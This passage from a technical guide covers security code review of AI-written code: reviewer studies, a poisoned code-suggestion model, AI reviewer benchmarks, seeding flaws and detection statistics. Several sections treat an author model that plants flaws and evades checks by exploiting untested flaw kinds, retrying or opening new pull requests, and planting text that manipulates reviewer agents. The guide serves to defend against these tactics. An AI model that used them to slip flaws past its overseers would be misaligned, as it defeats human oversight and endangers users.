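Years of professional experience made no significant difference in the experiment. Participants did better if they reviewed code often, or if they said they thought about vulnerabilities while programming. An experiment published in 2013 also found that more experience doesn't necessarily make a reviewer more accurate. In that experiment, 30 hired developers reviewed a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities, and none found all seven. Developers who reported more real flaws also tended to report more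 false ones.

*Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022) cites the 2013 experiment for the view that manual review may be too expensive, because it can take several reviewers to find one vulnerability. It also cites the opposite view from OWASP, which publishes security guidance, that security-focused review is probably the most effective way to find security bugs early.

Security flaws also get past reviewers in real projects. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) identified 239 security defects that had escaped code review in Chromium OS, an open-source operating system. That count excludes the defects reviewers caught, so it doesn't show how often they miss one. Reviewers may miss security flaws partly because they mostly look for other things. Braz and colleagues cite an estimate that about 1% of review comments in the related Chromium project concern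 possible security flaws.

### Asking reviewers to look for security problems

Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, tested whether a simple instruction changes this. They had 150 people review a 160-line Java change for registering users on a website. The change had two flaws. If a database command failed, the program wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file. It also used MD5, an outdated hash function, to protect stored passwords. The researchers assigned participants at random to four groups with different instructions:

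| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the password in the log | Found the outdated hash function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about security | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| The same, with a 22-item checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| The same, with a 7-item checklist for this change | 41 | 46% | 68% |

Across both flaws combined, the instruction alone raised the detection rate from 12% to 54%, a factor of about 4.5. The paper's headline figure, that instructed reviewers were eight times more likely to find a vulnerability, is a ratio of odds rather than of detection rates.

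Participants without the instruction often said they had concentrated on other things, such as readability. Three said finding the outdated hash function, MD5, wasn't their responsibility, and one of them assumed somebody else would check security. An instruction can correct that assumption, but many instructed reviewers still accepted MD5 because they didn't know it was unsafe.

The checklists made no significant difference, even though both contained items that pointed to the two flaws. The groups were too small to rule out a modest benefit, and a few participants ignored the checklist or read it only after finishing their review. The result is still a reason not to rely on a checklist to make up for a reviewer's lack of knowledge or attention.

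Reviewers who took longer found the logged password more often, and those who were interrupted found it less often. This evidence is weaker than the evidence for the instruction's effect, because the researchers didn't assign the review times and careful people may have taken longer. Neither time nor interruptions had a significant effect on whether reviewers found the hash function.

Every participant in both experiments reviewed flawed code, so the results don't include a false-alarm rate. The instruction may only have made people more willing to flag code, as a change of wording does with AI reviewers. But participants got credit only for pointing out the actual flaw, so flagging code at random wouldn't have helped them. The flaws were common, undisguised mistakes, and people would probably find a smaller share of flaws hidden on purpose.

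### Insecure suggestions from a poisoned model

A programmer who accepts a suggestion from an AI tool is also reviewing code, although usually in a hurry and to get a program working. *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2023) studied what happens when the suggestions are deliberately insecure. The researchers trained a small language model to suggest vulnerable code for three Python tasks: encrypting social security numbers, looking up student records in a database, and finding the internet address of a domain name.

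Thirty professional programmers from three companies did the tasks. Ten used the poisoned model to generate code from a description, ten used it to complete code as they typed, and ten had no AI tool. All of them could search the web. The researchers didn't tell them about the poisoning or that the study was about security. These are the shares of programmers whose code had each flaw:

| Flaw | Poisoned generation tool | Poisoned completion tool | No tool |
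|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed encryption key | 100% | 80% | 44% |
| Weak encryption mode | 80% | 30% | 11% |
| SQL injection | 90% | 80% | 90% |
| Command injection (a visitor can run commands on the server) | 70% | 50% | 20% |

Almost all the flaws in code written with the generation tool came directly from its suggestions. Most programmers in that group skimmed the code and mainly checked whether it worked. Programmers using the completion tool usually started from web examples, so they accepted fewer of its insecure suggestions.

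The programmers without a tool did better on three of the four flaws, but not necessarily because they were more careful. Several copied the same web example, which happened to encrypt data securely. Eight avoided command injection by leaving a setting at its safe default without thinking about it. On the database task, nine of the ten wrote vulnerable code even without a poisoned model.

The experiment also had no group with an unpoisoned AI tool, so it can't separate the effect of the poisoning from the effect of using an AI tool at all. With only ten people in each group, one person changes a result by ten percentage points.

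Twelve of the 30 programmers worked in security, but they were not clearly better at avoiding the flaws. All eight specialists who had a poisoned tool used an insecure encryption key. Many specialists knew about the general dangers but said they had concentrated on making the program work in the time available. Oh and colleagues also surveyed 238 people, mostly computer science students, and asked them to find the vulnerable lines in two short pieces of code. Of these, 41% found the flaw in one piece, 18% found the flaw in the other, and only 8% found both.

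### Professional developers in 2026

Telling programmers that security matters doesn't guarantee secure code either. Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, hired 44 professional developers for two Java tasks and told them their code would be assessed for both correctness and security. One task was to set up an encrypted connection to a server, and the other was to use Google's login system to get a user's permission to read their Gmail. Each developer did one task with the AI coding assistant GitHub Copilot and the other without AI.

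None of the solutions was fully secure, with or without Copilot. The standard was strict, because a single mistake from the researchers' list of known mistakes was enough to fail a solution. In the connection task, for example, nobody checked that the server's certificate, which proves its identity, matched the server's name. Copilot raised the share of working solutions to the Gmail task from 45% to 91%, but had no significant effect on security.

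Most developers didn't realise that their code was insecure. When asked whether they had solved a task securely, they said no for only 8 of the 44 tasks done without Copilot and 3 of the 44 done with it. The difference was not statistically significant.

Only two developers deliberately raised security with Copilot. One of them asked for a security review after getting the program to work and received several recommendations, but did not fix the existing problems. The researchers later added a request for a security review to 38 of the saved conversations. Copilot corrected 13 of 14 outdated or unspecified encryption protocols and 42% of the missing name checks, but did not address several of the mistakes in the Gmail task.

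The study came out in July 2026, but Copilot ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Newer models may write more secure code and give better advice. The developers' overconfidence is less likely to depend on the model, since they also misjudged code they wrote without AI.

*From Preventive to Reactive* (Bappy, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) suggests why such problems reach the review stage. The researchers interviewed 15 professional software engineers and then watched them program with an AI agent. None of the engineers put security requirements in their first request, not even those who had just described the relevant dangers in the interview. They thought about security later, when reading the agent's code, and by then they had to weigh it against time pressure. They also trusted routine code and security-critical code to a similar degree.

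Some engineers took their own precautions, such as limiting what an agent could access or asking it afterwards about remaining security problems. Fifteen people are too few to estimate how common any of this is. But if engineers leave security until the review, the review has to catch mistakes they might once have avoided while writing the code.

### What more code does to review time

AI tools can produce code faster than people can read it. In the study by Mousavi and colleagues, developers with Copilot finished the simpler task in 14 minutes on average, compared with 26 minutes without it. A developer who did only such tasks could therefore produce almost twice as many changes in the same time, all of which would need review.

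According to *The End of Code Review* by Monperrus (2026), developers at large organisations spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on reviews. Suppose that a developer spends five hours a week on them, or 12.5% of a 40-hour week. The time available for each change is

minutes per change = 300 / number of changes.

| Changes a week | Minutes for each in five hours | Hours needed for 30 minutes each |
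|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 5 |
| 20 | 15 | 10 |
| 40 | 7.5 | 20 |

If the number of changes doubles, the developer has to halve the time for each or spend a quarter of the week on reviews. The last row shows a fourfold increase, which is how much GitHub's count of merged pull requests rose in a year. That count covers all of GitHub, whose number of users also changes, so individual reviewers don't necessarily have four times as much to read.

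No experiment described above shows how much detection falls when review time is halved. Reviewers who took longer were more likely to find the logged password, which suggests that detection would fall for at least some flaws. A reviewer with too little time is also more likely to approve a change because the code looks tidy and the tests pass.

A team can spend more of its review time on sensitive changes. With five hours for 20 changes, a reviewer could spend 40 minutes on each of the five that affect logins, permissions or payments, and just under seven minutes on each of the others. The team should identify the sensitive changes by the files and functions they affect, because the author model's description might make a dangerous change sound routine. It should also fully review a few of the other changes, chosen at random. Otherwise an author model could learn which parts of the program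 nobody reads closely.

### The argument for replacing human review

Monperrus, one of the researchers who repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with coding agents, argues that AI agents should take over most code review. He thinks they can already find defects, enforce a consistent style, spread knowledge and keep colleagues informed about the code, which is everything that teams expect from review. An agent can read the whole repository, run the tests and propose a fix at any hour. People are slower, and research at Microsoft suggests that their reviews rarely find deep errors in a program's logic.

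He considers it a dead end to have AI write the code and people approve it. He argues that people can't read the code closely enough to give real assurance, and that the growing queue makes them approve changes even faster. He offers no new measurements, but the experiments give him some support, since reviewers who were told nothing about security found only 12% of the flaws. In OpenAI's work on CriticGPT, AI critics also found more inserted bugs than paid human reviewers did.

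His evidence that agents are ready is weaker. Much of it comes from SWE-bench, which doesn't test whether an agent can find a hidden flaw in someone else's code. He also describes agents' reviews as consistent and deterministic, but the same model can find a flaw on one run and miss it on another. In one test on real pull requests, even the best AI reviewers missed about two thirds of the known defects.

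Monperrus answers several objections himself:

- Agents can miss defects and still approve a change without expressing any doubt. He would require several independent agents to agree, and train them to say when they are unsure.
- An agent may have the same blind spots as the model that wrote the code. He suggests using specialised security models for the final check.
- Someone could hide text in the code that manipulates the reviewing agent. He accepts that nobody has fully solved this problem and that human reviewers don't have it.
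- Agents may not understand the long-term design of a system. He replies that teams should protect the design with written decisions and separate design reviews, because reviews of single changes rarely do so anyway.
- Someone has to be accountable for harm to users. He would deal with such questions when setting requirements and after release, and have agents pass uncertain or high-risk changes to a person.

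Letting reviewing agents decide when to involve a person is risky for planted flaws. A model that plants a flaw tries to make the change look safe, so the agents may not flag it for a person. Fixed rules about which changes a person must read are safer, because they apply even when the agents find nothing suspicious.

Monperrus would still have people review high-risk changes, new designs, code for which a named person is legally responsible, and changes whose correctness depends on requirements no agent has seen. Flaw B would belong to the last group if nobody had written down the ownership rule.

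People are therefore most useful for tasks that depend on information outside the code. One such task is writing the threat model, a description of what needs protection, who might attack it and what they can already do. For the invoice service, it should list invoices as confidential and logged-in customers as possible attackers. It should also cover an author model that hides flaws. Scanner rules, tests, fuzzing harnesses and requests to a reviewer model can all use this description, so an hour spent on it can improve many later checks.

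People can also review the design. A reviewer could ask why two routes load and send invoices, and move the ownership check into `load_invoice` so that both rely on it. The number of design reviews doesn't have to grow as fast as the number of changes.

Reviewing threat models and designs can't replace all reading of code. The model writing the code could still add a fixed password to a well-designed login. For now, the evidence supports having agents review every change, while people review threat models and designs and read sensitive changes before approving them.

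### A procedure for human reviewers

The experiments support some parts of a review procedure much better than others:

1. Ask a security question before the reviewer opens the change. For the invoice service it could be: "How could someone use this change to log in as another customer, see another customer's invoice or get around the daily limit?" This step has the best support, because the random assignment in *Less is More* makes it likely that the instruction itself caused the improvement. The instruction in that experiment was general, though, and nobody has tested whether naming the team's rules works better.

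2. Use a short checklist as a record. In the same experiment, checklists did not significantly increase detection, so the case for them is practical. The reviewer should answer each question with the line that enforces the rule, not just a tick. For the ownership rule, the reviewer would have to name such a line for every route and would find none for the print route. A checklist can also lead people to stop thinking once they have answered every item, so the last question should ask what else could go wrong.

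3. Limit the size of the change and set aside uninterrupted time. The support here is partial. Longer and less interrupted reviews found one of the two flaws more often, but the researchers didn't control either factor. They also didn't compare large changes with small ones. AI reviewers detected far fewer planted flaws when they reviewed many changes together, which may or may not apply to people. A team can start with changes of up to about 160 lines and half an hour for each, then adjust both by testing its reviewers on known flaws. The 160 lines are simply the size used in the experiment, not a proven limit.

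4. Read the code before the explanation. None of these experiments tested this on people, and the reason for doing it comes from AI reviewers, whose verdicts changed with the description they received. The reviewer first writes down in a sentence or two what the code does and who can use it. For the print route, this might be "sends any invoice to any logged-in customer." The author model's description might say "lets customers print their invoices." Comparing the two sentences reveals flaw B. The reviewer should also save the reviewer model's findings until this point, so that a clean report doesn't discourage a careful reading.

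## Measuring what the checks miss, from crude flaws to subtle ones

A team can measure what its checks miss by planting known flaws in the code, which is called seeding. A single overall detection rate can mislead, because a check that catches nearly every hard-coded password may catch very few missing permission checks. The team therefore has to work out how subtle each planted flaw is and calculate a separate rate for the subtle ones.

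### Four parts of subtlety

A flaw can be subtle in several ways, and each of them causes trouble for different checks. Four can be measured, at least roughly:

| Part | How to measure it | Checks it weakens most |
|---|---|---|
| Rarity of the trigger | share of realistic inputs that set off the flaw | generated tests, comparison with other implementations, fuzzing |
| Distance between the pieces | number of functions or files that someone has to read together | pattern rules, reviewers who see only the change |
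| Ordinary look of each piece | share of readers who pick out the piece when it is mixed with harmless code | people, reviewer models, pattern rules |
| Knowledge needed to see the harm | number of facts about the system that the code doesn't contain | every check that lacks the relevant rule |

The order from crude to subtle is a way of organising the evidence, not an established scale. A flaw can also be subtle in one way and crude in another, as the sample program shows. Flaw A, the fixed password, has an extremely rare trigger but looks odd to almost any reader. Flaw B, the missing ownership check, is easy to trigger, but to notice it a reader has to compare two functions or know who may see an invoice. Flaw C, the 101st download, is also easy to trigger, but it looks completely ordinary and takes the most knowledge to recognise.

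### Rare triggers and distant pieces

Random tests almost never set off a flaw with a very rare trigger, and a smarter search helps but still fails on some programs. *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* (2026) gave AI models the source code of open-source projects with confirmed vulnerabilities and asked for inputs that crash them. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, found a bug in 60 of the 77 tasks, and no model found a crashing input in 13. A rare trigger is only one possible reason for those 13 failures.

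*RepoAudit* (2025) provides more direct evidence about distance. It presents an AI agent that searches whole repositories for bugs. For comparison, the researchers gave a model the functions involved in the agent's correct findings, with a plain request to find bugs. The model found 1 bug when it saw one function at a time and 10 when it saw the related functions together.

A reviewer can also overlook a flaw because too much other code surrounds it. Sovrano, Bauer and Bacchelli (2025), in *Large Language Models for In-File Vulnerability Localization*, tested six models, including GPT-4o, on more than 750 files with a known vulnerability and on the corrected versions. In a second experiment, they moved the same vulnerable lines to different places in files of different lengths. The models missed significantly more flaws towards the end of long files. Splitting the files into smaller parts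 raised the average detection rate by more than 37%. All six models are old, so the size of the effect has probably changed.

Splitting can put the two halves of a flaw in different parts, which is another reason to combine a file-by-file pass with an agent that can follow calls from one function to another. In Kumar's test, adding file contents made models worse specifically at finding issues that depended on context, so pasting in whole files is no substitute for such an agent.

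*LLM4SZZ* (2025) examined 50 cases in which a model, asked to trace a bug back to the change that introduced it, had failed to understand the bug. In 32 of them, the model had received between 330 and 1,887 lines of code. The other 18 depended on a tiny difference, such as two statements in a different order or one changed word in a long text. Without a similar count for the successful cases, these numbers can't show how much long inputs or tiny differences lower the success rate.

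### Flaws that look like ordinary code

Pellew and Raza found that rule-based scanners could match language models at detecting recognisable patterns such as hard-coded secrets, but caught only 24% of command injection flaws, compared with 83% for the language models.

The best-known warning about language models is *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2024), which tested StarCoder2, a 7-billion-parameter model that was then among the best for code. Its F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate, was 68.26% on BigVul, an older dataset, but only 3.09% on PrimeVul, a cleaner dataset that the researchers had built.

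Subtlety explains only part of this fall. BigVul labels every function that a security fix touched as vulnerable, and only about a quarter of those labels are right. Nearly 13% of its test examples are exact copies of training examples. PrimeVul has no such copies, and between 86% and 92% of its labels are right. Only about 3% of its functions are vulnerable, which lowers precision and therefore F1. StarCoder2 was also trained on BigVul's wrong labels, and it scored 18.05% when trained on PrimeVul instead.

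Scores on the full PrimeVul dataset were still low a year later. In *LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics* (2025), the best model had an F1 score of 20.69%, compared with about 4% for guessing. A simple classifier that used only measurements of the code, such as its size, reached 20.32%.

PrimeVul also contains pairs of functions, one vulnerable and the other its fixed version. A model gets credit only if it flags the first and clears the second. This is a good test for flaws that look ordinary, because the two functions are often nearly identical. Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, gave 200 of these pairs to seven models, which got between 7% and 18% right. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 9% and GPT-5.2 scored 8%, no better than the 13% that GPT-4 scored in 2024.

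The models mostly reacted to the code that both versions shared. On a larger set of 1,000 pairs, GPT-5.2 called both versions vulnerable 82% of the time. Of the 68 models in the study, 64 gave both versions the same answer more often than chance would explain. A model that flags each function at random with probability p gets p(1 − p) of the pairs right and reverses the same share, so Cichoń and Dmitruk subtract the reversed pairs from the correct ones. For 37 models, the result was not clearly different from zero.

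F1 scores can obscure this weakness, because a model that flags every function in a balanced set of pairs scores 0.67. GPT-5.2 scored 0.672 on the larger set. *VulTriage* (2026) reports an F1 score only slightly higher, 0.69, for a system that gives the model extra information about the code. But that system got 147 of 435 PrimeVul pairs (34%) right, while flagging every function would have got none right.

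These tests are harder than a normal review because the model sees only one function, and some of the flaws can't be recognised without the code that calls it. Cichoń and Dmitruk also cite a much better result, 64% on the 435 pairs, for a multi-agent system that first writes down how the code should behave. This suggests that part of the problem is missing information about what the function is supposed to do.

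### Flaws that depend on knowledge of the system

Other experiments have tested more directly how much a written rule helps. *One Bug, Hundreds Behind* (2025) tested six models on recognising bugs of known types in short pieces of code. Without further information, most scored no better than the 25% expected from guessing. When the prompt included a written coding rule, Llama-4 scored 79.1%. The rule described the kind of bug to look for, which also made the task easier.

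In *Fixed or Deleted?*, Wynter (2026) planted 31 defects in 25 pull requests to open-source projects. Three Claude models each reviewed every pull request five times and repaired any problems they found. Some defects were visible in the code, such as a renamed function that other code still called by its old name. Others broke a project rule, such as one that code for storing data must not depend on code for web pages. Without a checker's help, the models repaired the visible defects in at least 14 of 15 runs, but they repaired violations of architecture rules like this one in only 5 to 19 of 45 runs, depending on the model. When a checker pointed out the violation and its location, they repaired it in 35 to 45 of the 45 runs.

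The experiment measured whether models repaired defects, so a model that noticed a defect but fixed it badly counted as a failure. Wynter's company also sells the checker. Nine free scanning tools together found only 8 of the 31 defects, but they ran with standard settings and mostly could not take the projects' rules into account.

*CR-Bench* (2026) reports a related weakness in AI reviewers, which had trouble with defects that depended on outside systems or libraries not shown in the change. The reviewers did better on severe defects than on minor ones, but a severe defect, such as a missing ownership check, can still be hard to see.

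### Theori's scan of 28 AI-built applications

Knowledge of the system also seems to affect which mistakes AI models make when they write code. The security company Theori had AI agents build or rewrite 28 applications and searched them for flaws with its own product, Xint. Five models from Anthropic and OpenAI wrote 27 small applications, some from a careful specification and some from a casual request. The last application was a large message-board system, originally written in PHP, which AI had rewritten to make it more secure.

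According to Xint's *The Top Security Vulnerabilities Generated by AI Code*, the models usually handled database commands and user input safely, though Theori had expected many textbook injection flaws. Missing ownership checks and similar permission errors made up 22 of the 196 findings (11%) in the small applications and 66 of the 238 (28%) in the large one.

Andrew Wesie, Theori's technology chief, said in Help Net Security's *The AI code vulnerabilities that grow with your app* that well-documented flaws are simpler and take less context to identify and fix. A rule about who may see what can apply to hundreds of routes in a large application, so there are many places where a model can omit it. Flaw B is a small example of this mistake. Wesie also pointed to missing limits on server use, because a model can't determine how many requests the service should handle unless somebody specifies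 it.

The comparison is weaker than it appears from the two percentages. They are shares of findings, not detection rates or counts per line of code, so one share can rise because another falls. Missing limits on resource use accounted for 71 findings in the small applications and 22 in the large one. Excluding those findings, the share of permission errors still rises, from 18% to 31%. There was also only one large application, which started from existing code, and Theori made no comparison with human programmers.

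The finding about injection applies mainly to the small applications. Theori's charts imply that the small applications had only 3 flaws in the group that includes cross-site scripting, where an attacker gets code to run in another visitor's browser. The large application had 32, plus 9 flaws that could let an attacker run commands or code on the server. The report is also inconsistent about how Theori confirmed the findings. Theori mentions proofs that the flaws could be exploited on one page, but writes on another that nobody ran them as live exploits.

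Even so, the scan is a reason not to test a check mainly on textbook injections. A check could score well on those and still miss permission errors, which may be more common in large AI-written programs.

### Tests that grade their flaws

Few tests grade planted flaws by subtlety. *VulnRepairEval* (2025) comes close, although it uses real vulnerabilities and measures repair. Security experts sorted the vulnerabilities into easy, medium and hard by how technically difficult they were to find and exploit. The hard ones were typically design errors, such as one that allowed encryption to be bypassed. Models were less successful at repairing vulnerabilities as the difficulty rose. In several cases, a model identified the problem but understated its severity.

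*Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) describes a way to plant flaws in large numbers. A language model decided which types of flaw would make sense in a given file, then rewrote the file to include one, three, five or nine of them. This produced about 16,000 files in four programming languages. These levels measure how many flaws a file contains, not how hard each one is to see.

The largest public example of planting flaws by hand is a competition run by DARPA, a US defence research agency. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes its final in August 2025, in which seven automated systems searched for 63 flaws in versions of 24 open-source projects. The organisers made most of the flaws themselves, modelling them on old ones, so that the flaws wouldn't be in the AI models' training data. Some of the code contained no planted flaw. The organisers also sent out 13 scanner warnings, 5 of which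 were false, to test whether the systems could identify the false ones.

Changes with a planted flaw had 163 to 1,407 changed lines, while those without one had 3,200 to more than a million. This would be a problem in a test of reviewers, because anyone who noticed the difference could guess which changes were flawed from their size alone.

### How to seed flaws

Public tests can't tell a team how well its own checks work on its own code. To find out, the team can do its own seeding:

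1. Make a sealed copy of the repository. It should be on a machine that can't publish releases or send changes back to the real repository. Somebody outside the review team makes the copy and keeps the list of flaws where neither reviewers nor AI tools can read it. The flaws should also be new. As *OpenAnt* (2026) warns, a model's high score on a public benchmark may come from memory.

2. Plant flaws of several grades. Bugs that the team has already fixed are a good source, because undoing the fix brings back a realistic flaw. The altered programs used in mutation testing can supply some crude ones. Before any check runs, record how each flaw scores on the four parts of subtlety, and write a test that triggers it. If nobody can trigger it, it may not be a flaw at all, and a reviewer who passes it has done nothing wrong.

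3. Add plenty of clean changes. Some should be twins of the flawed ones that differ only in the flaw. A check that flags both twins hasn't recognised the flaw. No person should see both versions, and clean changes should have the same range of sizes and descriptions as flawed ones.

4. Keep reviewers unaware of which changes are tests. The changes should reach them through the usual review tool, set up so that an approval affects only the sealed copy. People find far more flaws when somebody asks them to look for security problems, so reviewers who know that they are looking at a test will probably do better than usual. The team can tell reviewers in advance that it runs such tests from time to time and ask for their agreement. A reviewer model should get the standard request, without any hint.

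5. Score each grade separately, and count a hit only if the finding names the right place and the harm. In Wynter's experiment, the largest model working alone repaired the defects in 45% of runs, but the defects were gone in 80%. In the remaining runs it had removed a new file or undone a renaming instead of correcting the problem.

6. Remove every flaw. Delete the sealed copy along with its branches, builds and backups, and have a second person go through the list. Then run the trigger tests against the real program. If one of them succeeds, a planted flaw may have escaped, and the team has to treat it like any other vulnerability.

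Seeding flaws takes a lot of work, and people who also design the checks may plant the same kinds of flaws they designed the checks to catch. It helps if someone who did not write the scanner rules or the reviewer model's prompts plants at least some of the flaws.

### What a small test can show

Suppose that a check catches 14 of 20 seeded flaws. The measured detection rate is 70%, but another 20 flaws of the same kind could give a different result. The Wilson interval, which Wynter also uses, gives a range of plausible values for the true rate. If p is the measured rate, n the number of flaws and z = 1.96 for a 95% interval, its ends are

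[p + z² / 2n ± z × √(p(1 − p) / n + z² / 4n²)] / (1 + z² / n).

For 14 of 20, this gives 48% to 85%. The check may therefore miss anything from about one flaw in seven to half of them. The ranges become wider still when the team splits the same 20 flaws by grade (the counts are invented):

| Grade | Caught | Detection rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crude | 7 of 7 | 100% | 65% to 100% |
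| Medium | 5 of 7 | 71% | 36% to 92% |
| Subtle | 2 of 6 | 33% | 10% to 70% |

The overall 70% rate mostly reflects how many flaws of each grade the team planted. If it had planted only crude flaws, the same check would have looked almost perfect. But six subtle flaws are too few to show much about how well the check catches that grade. To estimate a rate near 70% to within about ten percentage points, a team needs around 80 flaws of the grade being measured, which it may have to collect over several rounds.

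Repeating a test on the same flaws reduces uncertainty less than testing more flaws does. In Wynter's experiment, the smallest model working alone produced 32 acceptable repairs in 125 runs, or 26%. If all runs were independent, the 95% interval would be 19% to 34%. But the 125 runs covered only 25 pull requests, and runs on the same pull request tend to succeed or fail together. When Wynter allowed for this, the interval widened to between 11% and 41%.

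A check can also catch every seeded flaw in a test and still miss others. If it misses a share m of flaws, the chance that it catches all of n independent ones is (1 − m)ⁿ. With a miss rate of 9.5%, the chance of catching all 30 of 30 flaws is still 5%, so a perfect score on 30 flaws can't rule out a miss rate near 10%. At 95% confidence, the upper limit on the miss rate is roughly 3 / n. Showing that a check misses fewer than 1% of flaws would therefore take about 300 seeded flaws with no misses.

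### Estimating how many flaws two reviewers missed

Nobody has a complete list of the flaws in real code, but two independent reviews can give a rough estimate of how many there are. The method, called capture-recapture, comes from counting wild animals. Biologists estimate a fish population by marking and releasing one catch, then checking what share of a second catch has marks.

Suppose that one reviewer finds 12 flaws in a program, another finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The second reviewer found 6 of the first reviewer's 12, or half. If that reviewer finds half of all flaws, then 10 flaws are half of the total, which must be 20:

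total = 12 × 10 / 6 = 20.

Together the reviewers found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different flaws, so about 4 are still in the program.

This estimate is usually too low, because both reviewers tend to find the easy flaws. The overlap is then larger than it would be if every flaw were equally hard to find, and a larger overlap gives a smaller total. The same numbers could come from a program with 40 flaws, 10 easy and 30 hard:

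| Flaws | Number | First reviewer finds | Second reviewer finds | Both find, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 10 | 8 | 7 | 5.6 |
| Hard | 30 | 4 | 3 | 0.4 |
| All | 40 | 12 | 10 | 6 |

Here the two reviewers work independently, but the formula still gives 20 flaws when there are really 40, so 24 remain rather than the estimated 4. Calculating the total separately for each grade would correct the error in principle, but the reviewers may have no hard flaws in common, in which case the formula divides by zero.

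The estimate can be too low because it leaves out flaws too subtle for either reviewer to find. It can also be too high when the reviewers' lists hardly overlap, for example because one concentrated on logins and the other on payments. A high estimate is a reason to look further, but a team shouldn't stop looking just because the estimate is low.

Seeding the code with known flaws is another way to estimate the total number of real ones. If a check catches 14 of 20 seeded flaws and also finds 7 real ones, the real total may be 7 × 20 / 14 = 10. This works only if the real flaws are as easy to find as the seeded ones, which is doubtful when an author chose the real flaws to get past the checks.

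### Why seeded rates flatter a check

A seeded detection rate is an average over the flaws that the tester planted. An author model trying to plant a flaw would not choose from the same list at random. If a test covers 20 kinds of flaw equally, and the check always catches 18 and never catches the other 2, its detection rate is 90%. But an author model that knows about the gap can use one of the two missed kinds every time, and the check will catch nothing. The team should look at the detection rate for the worst grade or kind of flaw as well as the average. Even the worst result may be too favourable, since the author model could choose a kind that nobody thought to test.

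Retries have a similar effect, even if the author knows nothing about the gaps. If a check catches a share d of flawed changes, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts passes is 1 − dᵏ:

| Detection rate | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 97% | almost 100% |
| 90% | 10% | 41% | 88% |
| 99% | 1% | 5% | 18% |

A check that stops nine out of ten flawed changes will probably let at least one through if the author can try 20 times. To keep that risk below 5%, the check must catch more than 99.7% of flawed changes.

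Real attempts are rarely independent. A rule-based scanner gives the same result every time it checks the same code, so resubmitting unchanged code doesn't help. A reviewer model can give a different result each time, so asking it again until it approves also counts as a retry. If the author sees why a change failed, later attempts can improve, and the formula then understates the risk.

The team must therefore limit retries for an author who sees the verdicts. In the 90% example, a flaw gets through 10% of the time if the author has to stop after the first warning, and 27% of the time if the author gets three attempts. The limit has to apply to the author model and the task as a whole. Otherwise the model could start again by opening a new pull request, or a fresh session could repeat the attempt unnoticed.

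A strict limit also affects honest work. If every warning in the earlier example of 1,000 changes went to a person, 49 of the 64 warnings would be about clean code. The team can reduce the burden by applying the limit only to its private rules, specification tests and reviewer model, not to ordinary problems that public tools report. The person who handles a warning should also see every earlier version of the change.

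## Combining the checks and deciding whether to merge

No single check finds every planted flaw, so a team has to run several and use the results to decide whether to merge each change. This is difficult because most changes are clean, so most alarms are false, and because a second check often misses the same flaws as the first.

### Why most alarms are false

If 10 of 10,000 changes carry a planted flaw, a check with a detection rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 2% flags 6 of the flawed changes and about 200 of the 9,990 clean ones. Its precision is therefore 6 / 206, or about 3%. The share of flawed changes here is only illustrative, since nobody knows the real one.

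A higher detection rate would barely help. Even if the check caught all 10 flaws, its precision would be only 10 / 210, or about 5%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.2% would raise it to 23%. A second stage that examines only the flagged changes can achieve something similar. Suppose that it keeps 5 of the 6 true alarms and removes 95% of the false ones:

| | True alarms | False alarms | Precision | Flaws caught |
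|---|---|---|---|---|
| First check | 6 | 200 | 3% | 60% |
| After the second stage | 5 | 10 | 33% | 50% |

At ten minutes per alarm, a person would need 34 hours to check the first list and two and a half hours to check the second. The assumed rates are close to those of the best filters that Du and colleagues tested on ordinary bugs at Tencent. In those tests, a language model took 2 to 110 seconds and cost at most $0.12 per alarm, so filtering all 206 alarms would cost at most about $25.

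One of the 191 discarded alarms was a real flaw, and nobody who reads the final list can see it. Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First*, points out that a review system computes its reported error rate only on the findings it keeps. Discarding more findings can therefore lower the rate while hiding any real flaws among them. Kwon argues that a review isn't complete until somebody has checked the discarded findings. His own experiment covered only eight cases and found no significant differences between review methods, but his argument doesn't depend on the experiment.

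Checking a few discarded alarms will probably miss a rare flaw. A random sample of 20 from the 191 would include the real one only about 10% of the time. The team should also run seeded flaws through both stages and count how many the second stage discards.

### What several checks catch together

If checks with detection rates d₁, d₂ and d₃ miss flaws independently, the share that at least one of them catches is

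1 − (1 − d₁)(1 − d₂)(1 − d₃).

If three checks catch 50%, 40% and 30% of flaws and their misses are independent, together they catch 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7, or 79%. If the weaker checks catch only flaws that the strongest one also catches, the three together catch just 50%.

The team must also decide how many checks have to raise an alarm before it acts. If each of the three has a false-alarm rate of 2% and everything is independent, the 10,000 changes give these results:

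| Act if an alarm comes from | Flawed changes caught, of 10 | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| any check | 7.9 | 588 | 1.3% |
| at least two checks | 3.5 | 12 | 23% |
| all three | 0.6 | 0.1 | 88% |

Requiring checks to agree removes most false alarms, but it also discards more than half of the flaws that some check had caught. This rule works poorly for planted flaws, because often only one kind of check can find a particular flaw. It is better to send every alarm to a second stage, even if only one check raised it.

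Real checks usually fall between independence and complete overlap. For two checks with miss rates m₁ and m₂, the share of flaws that both miss is

m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)).

Here ρ is the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are independent. Two reviewers that each catch half of the flaws catch 75% together if ρ is 0, but only 61% if ρ is 0.56.

### How often language models make the same mistakes

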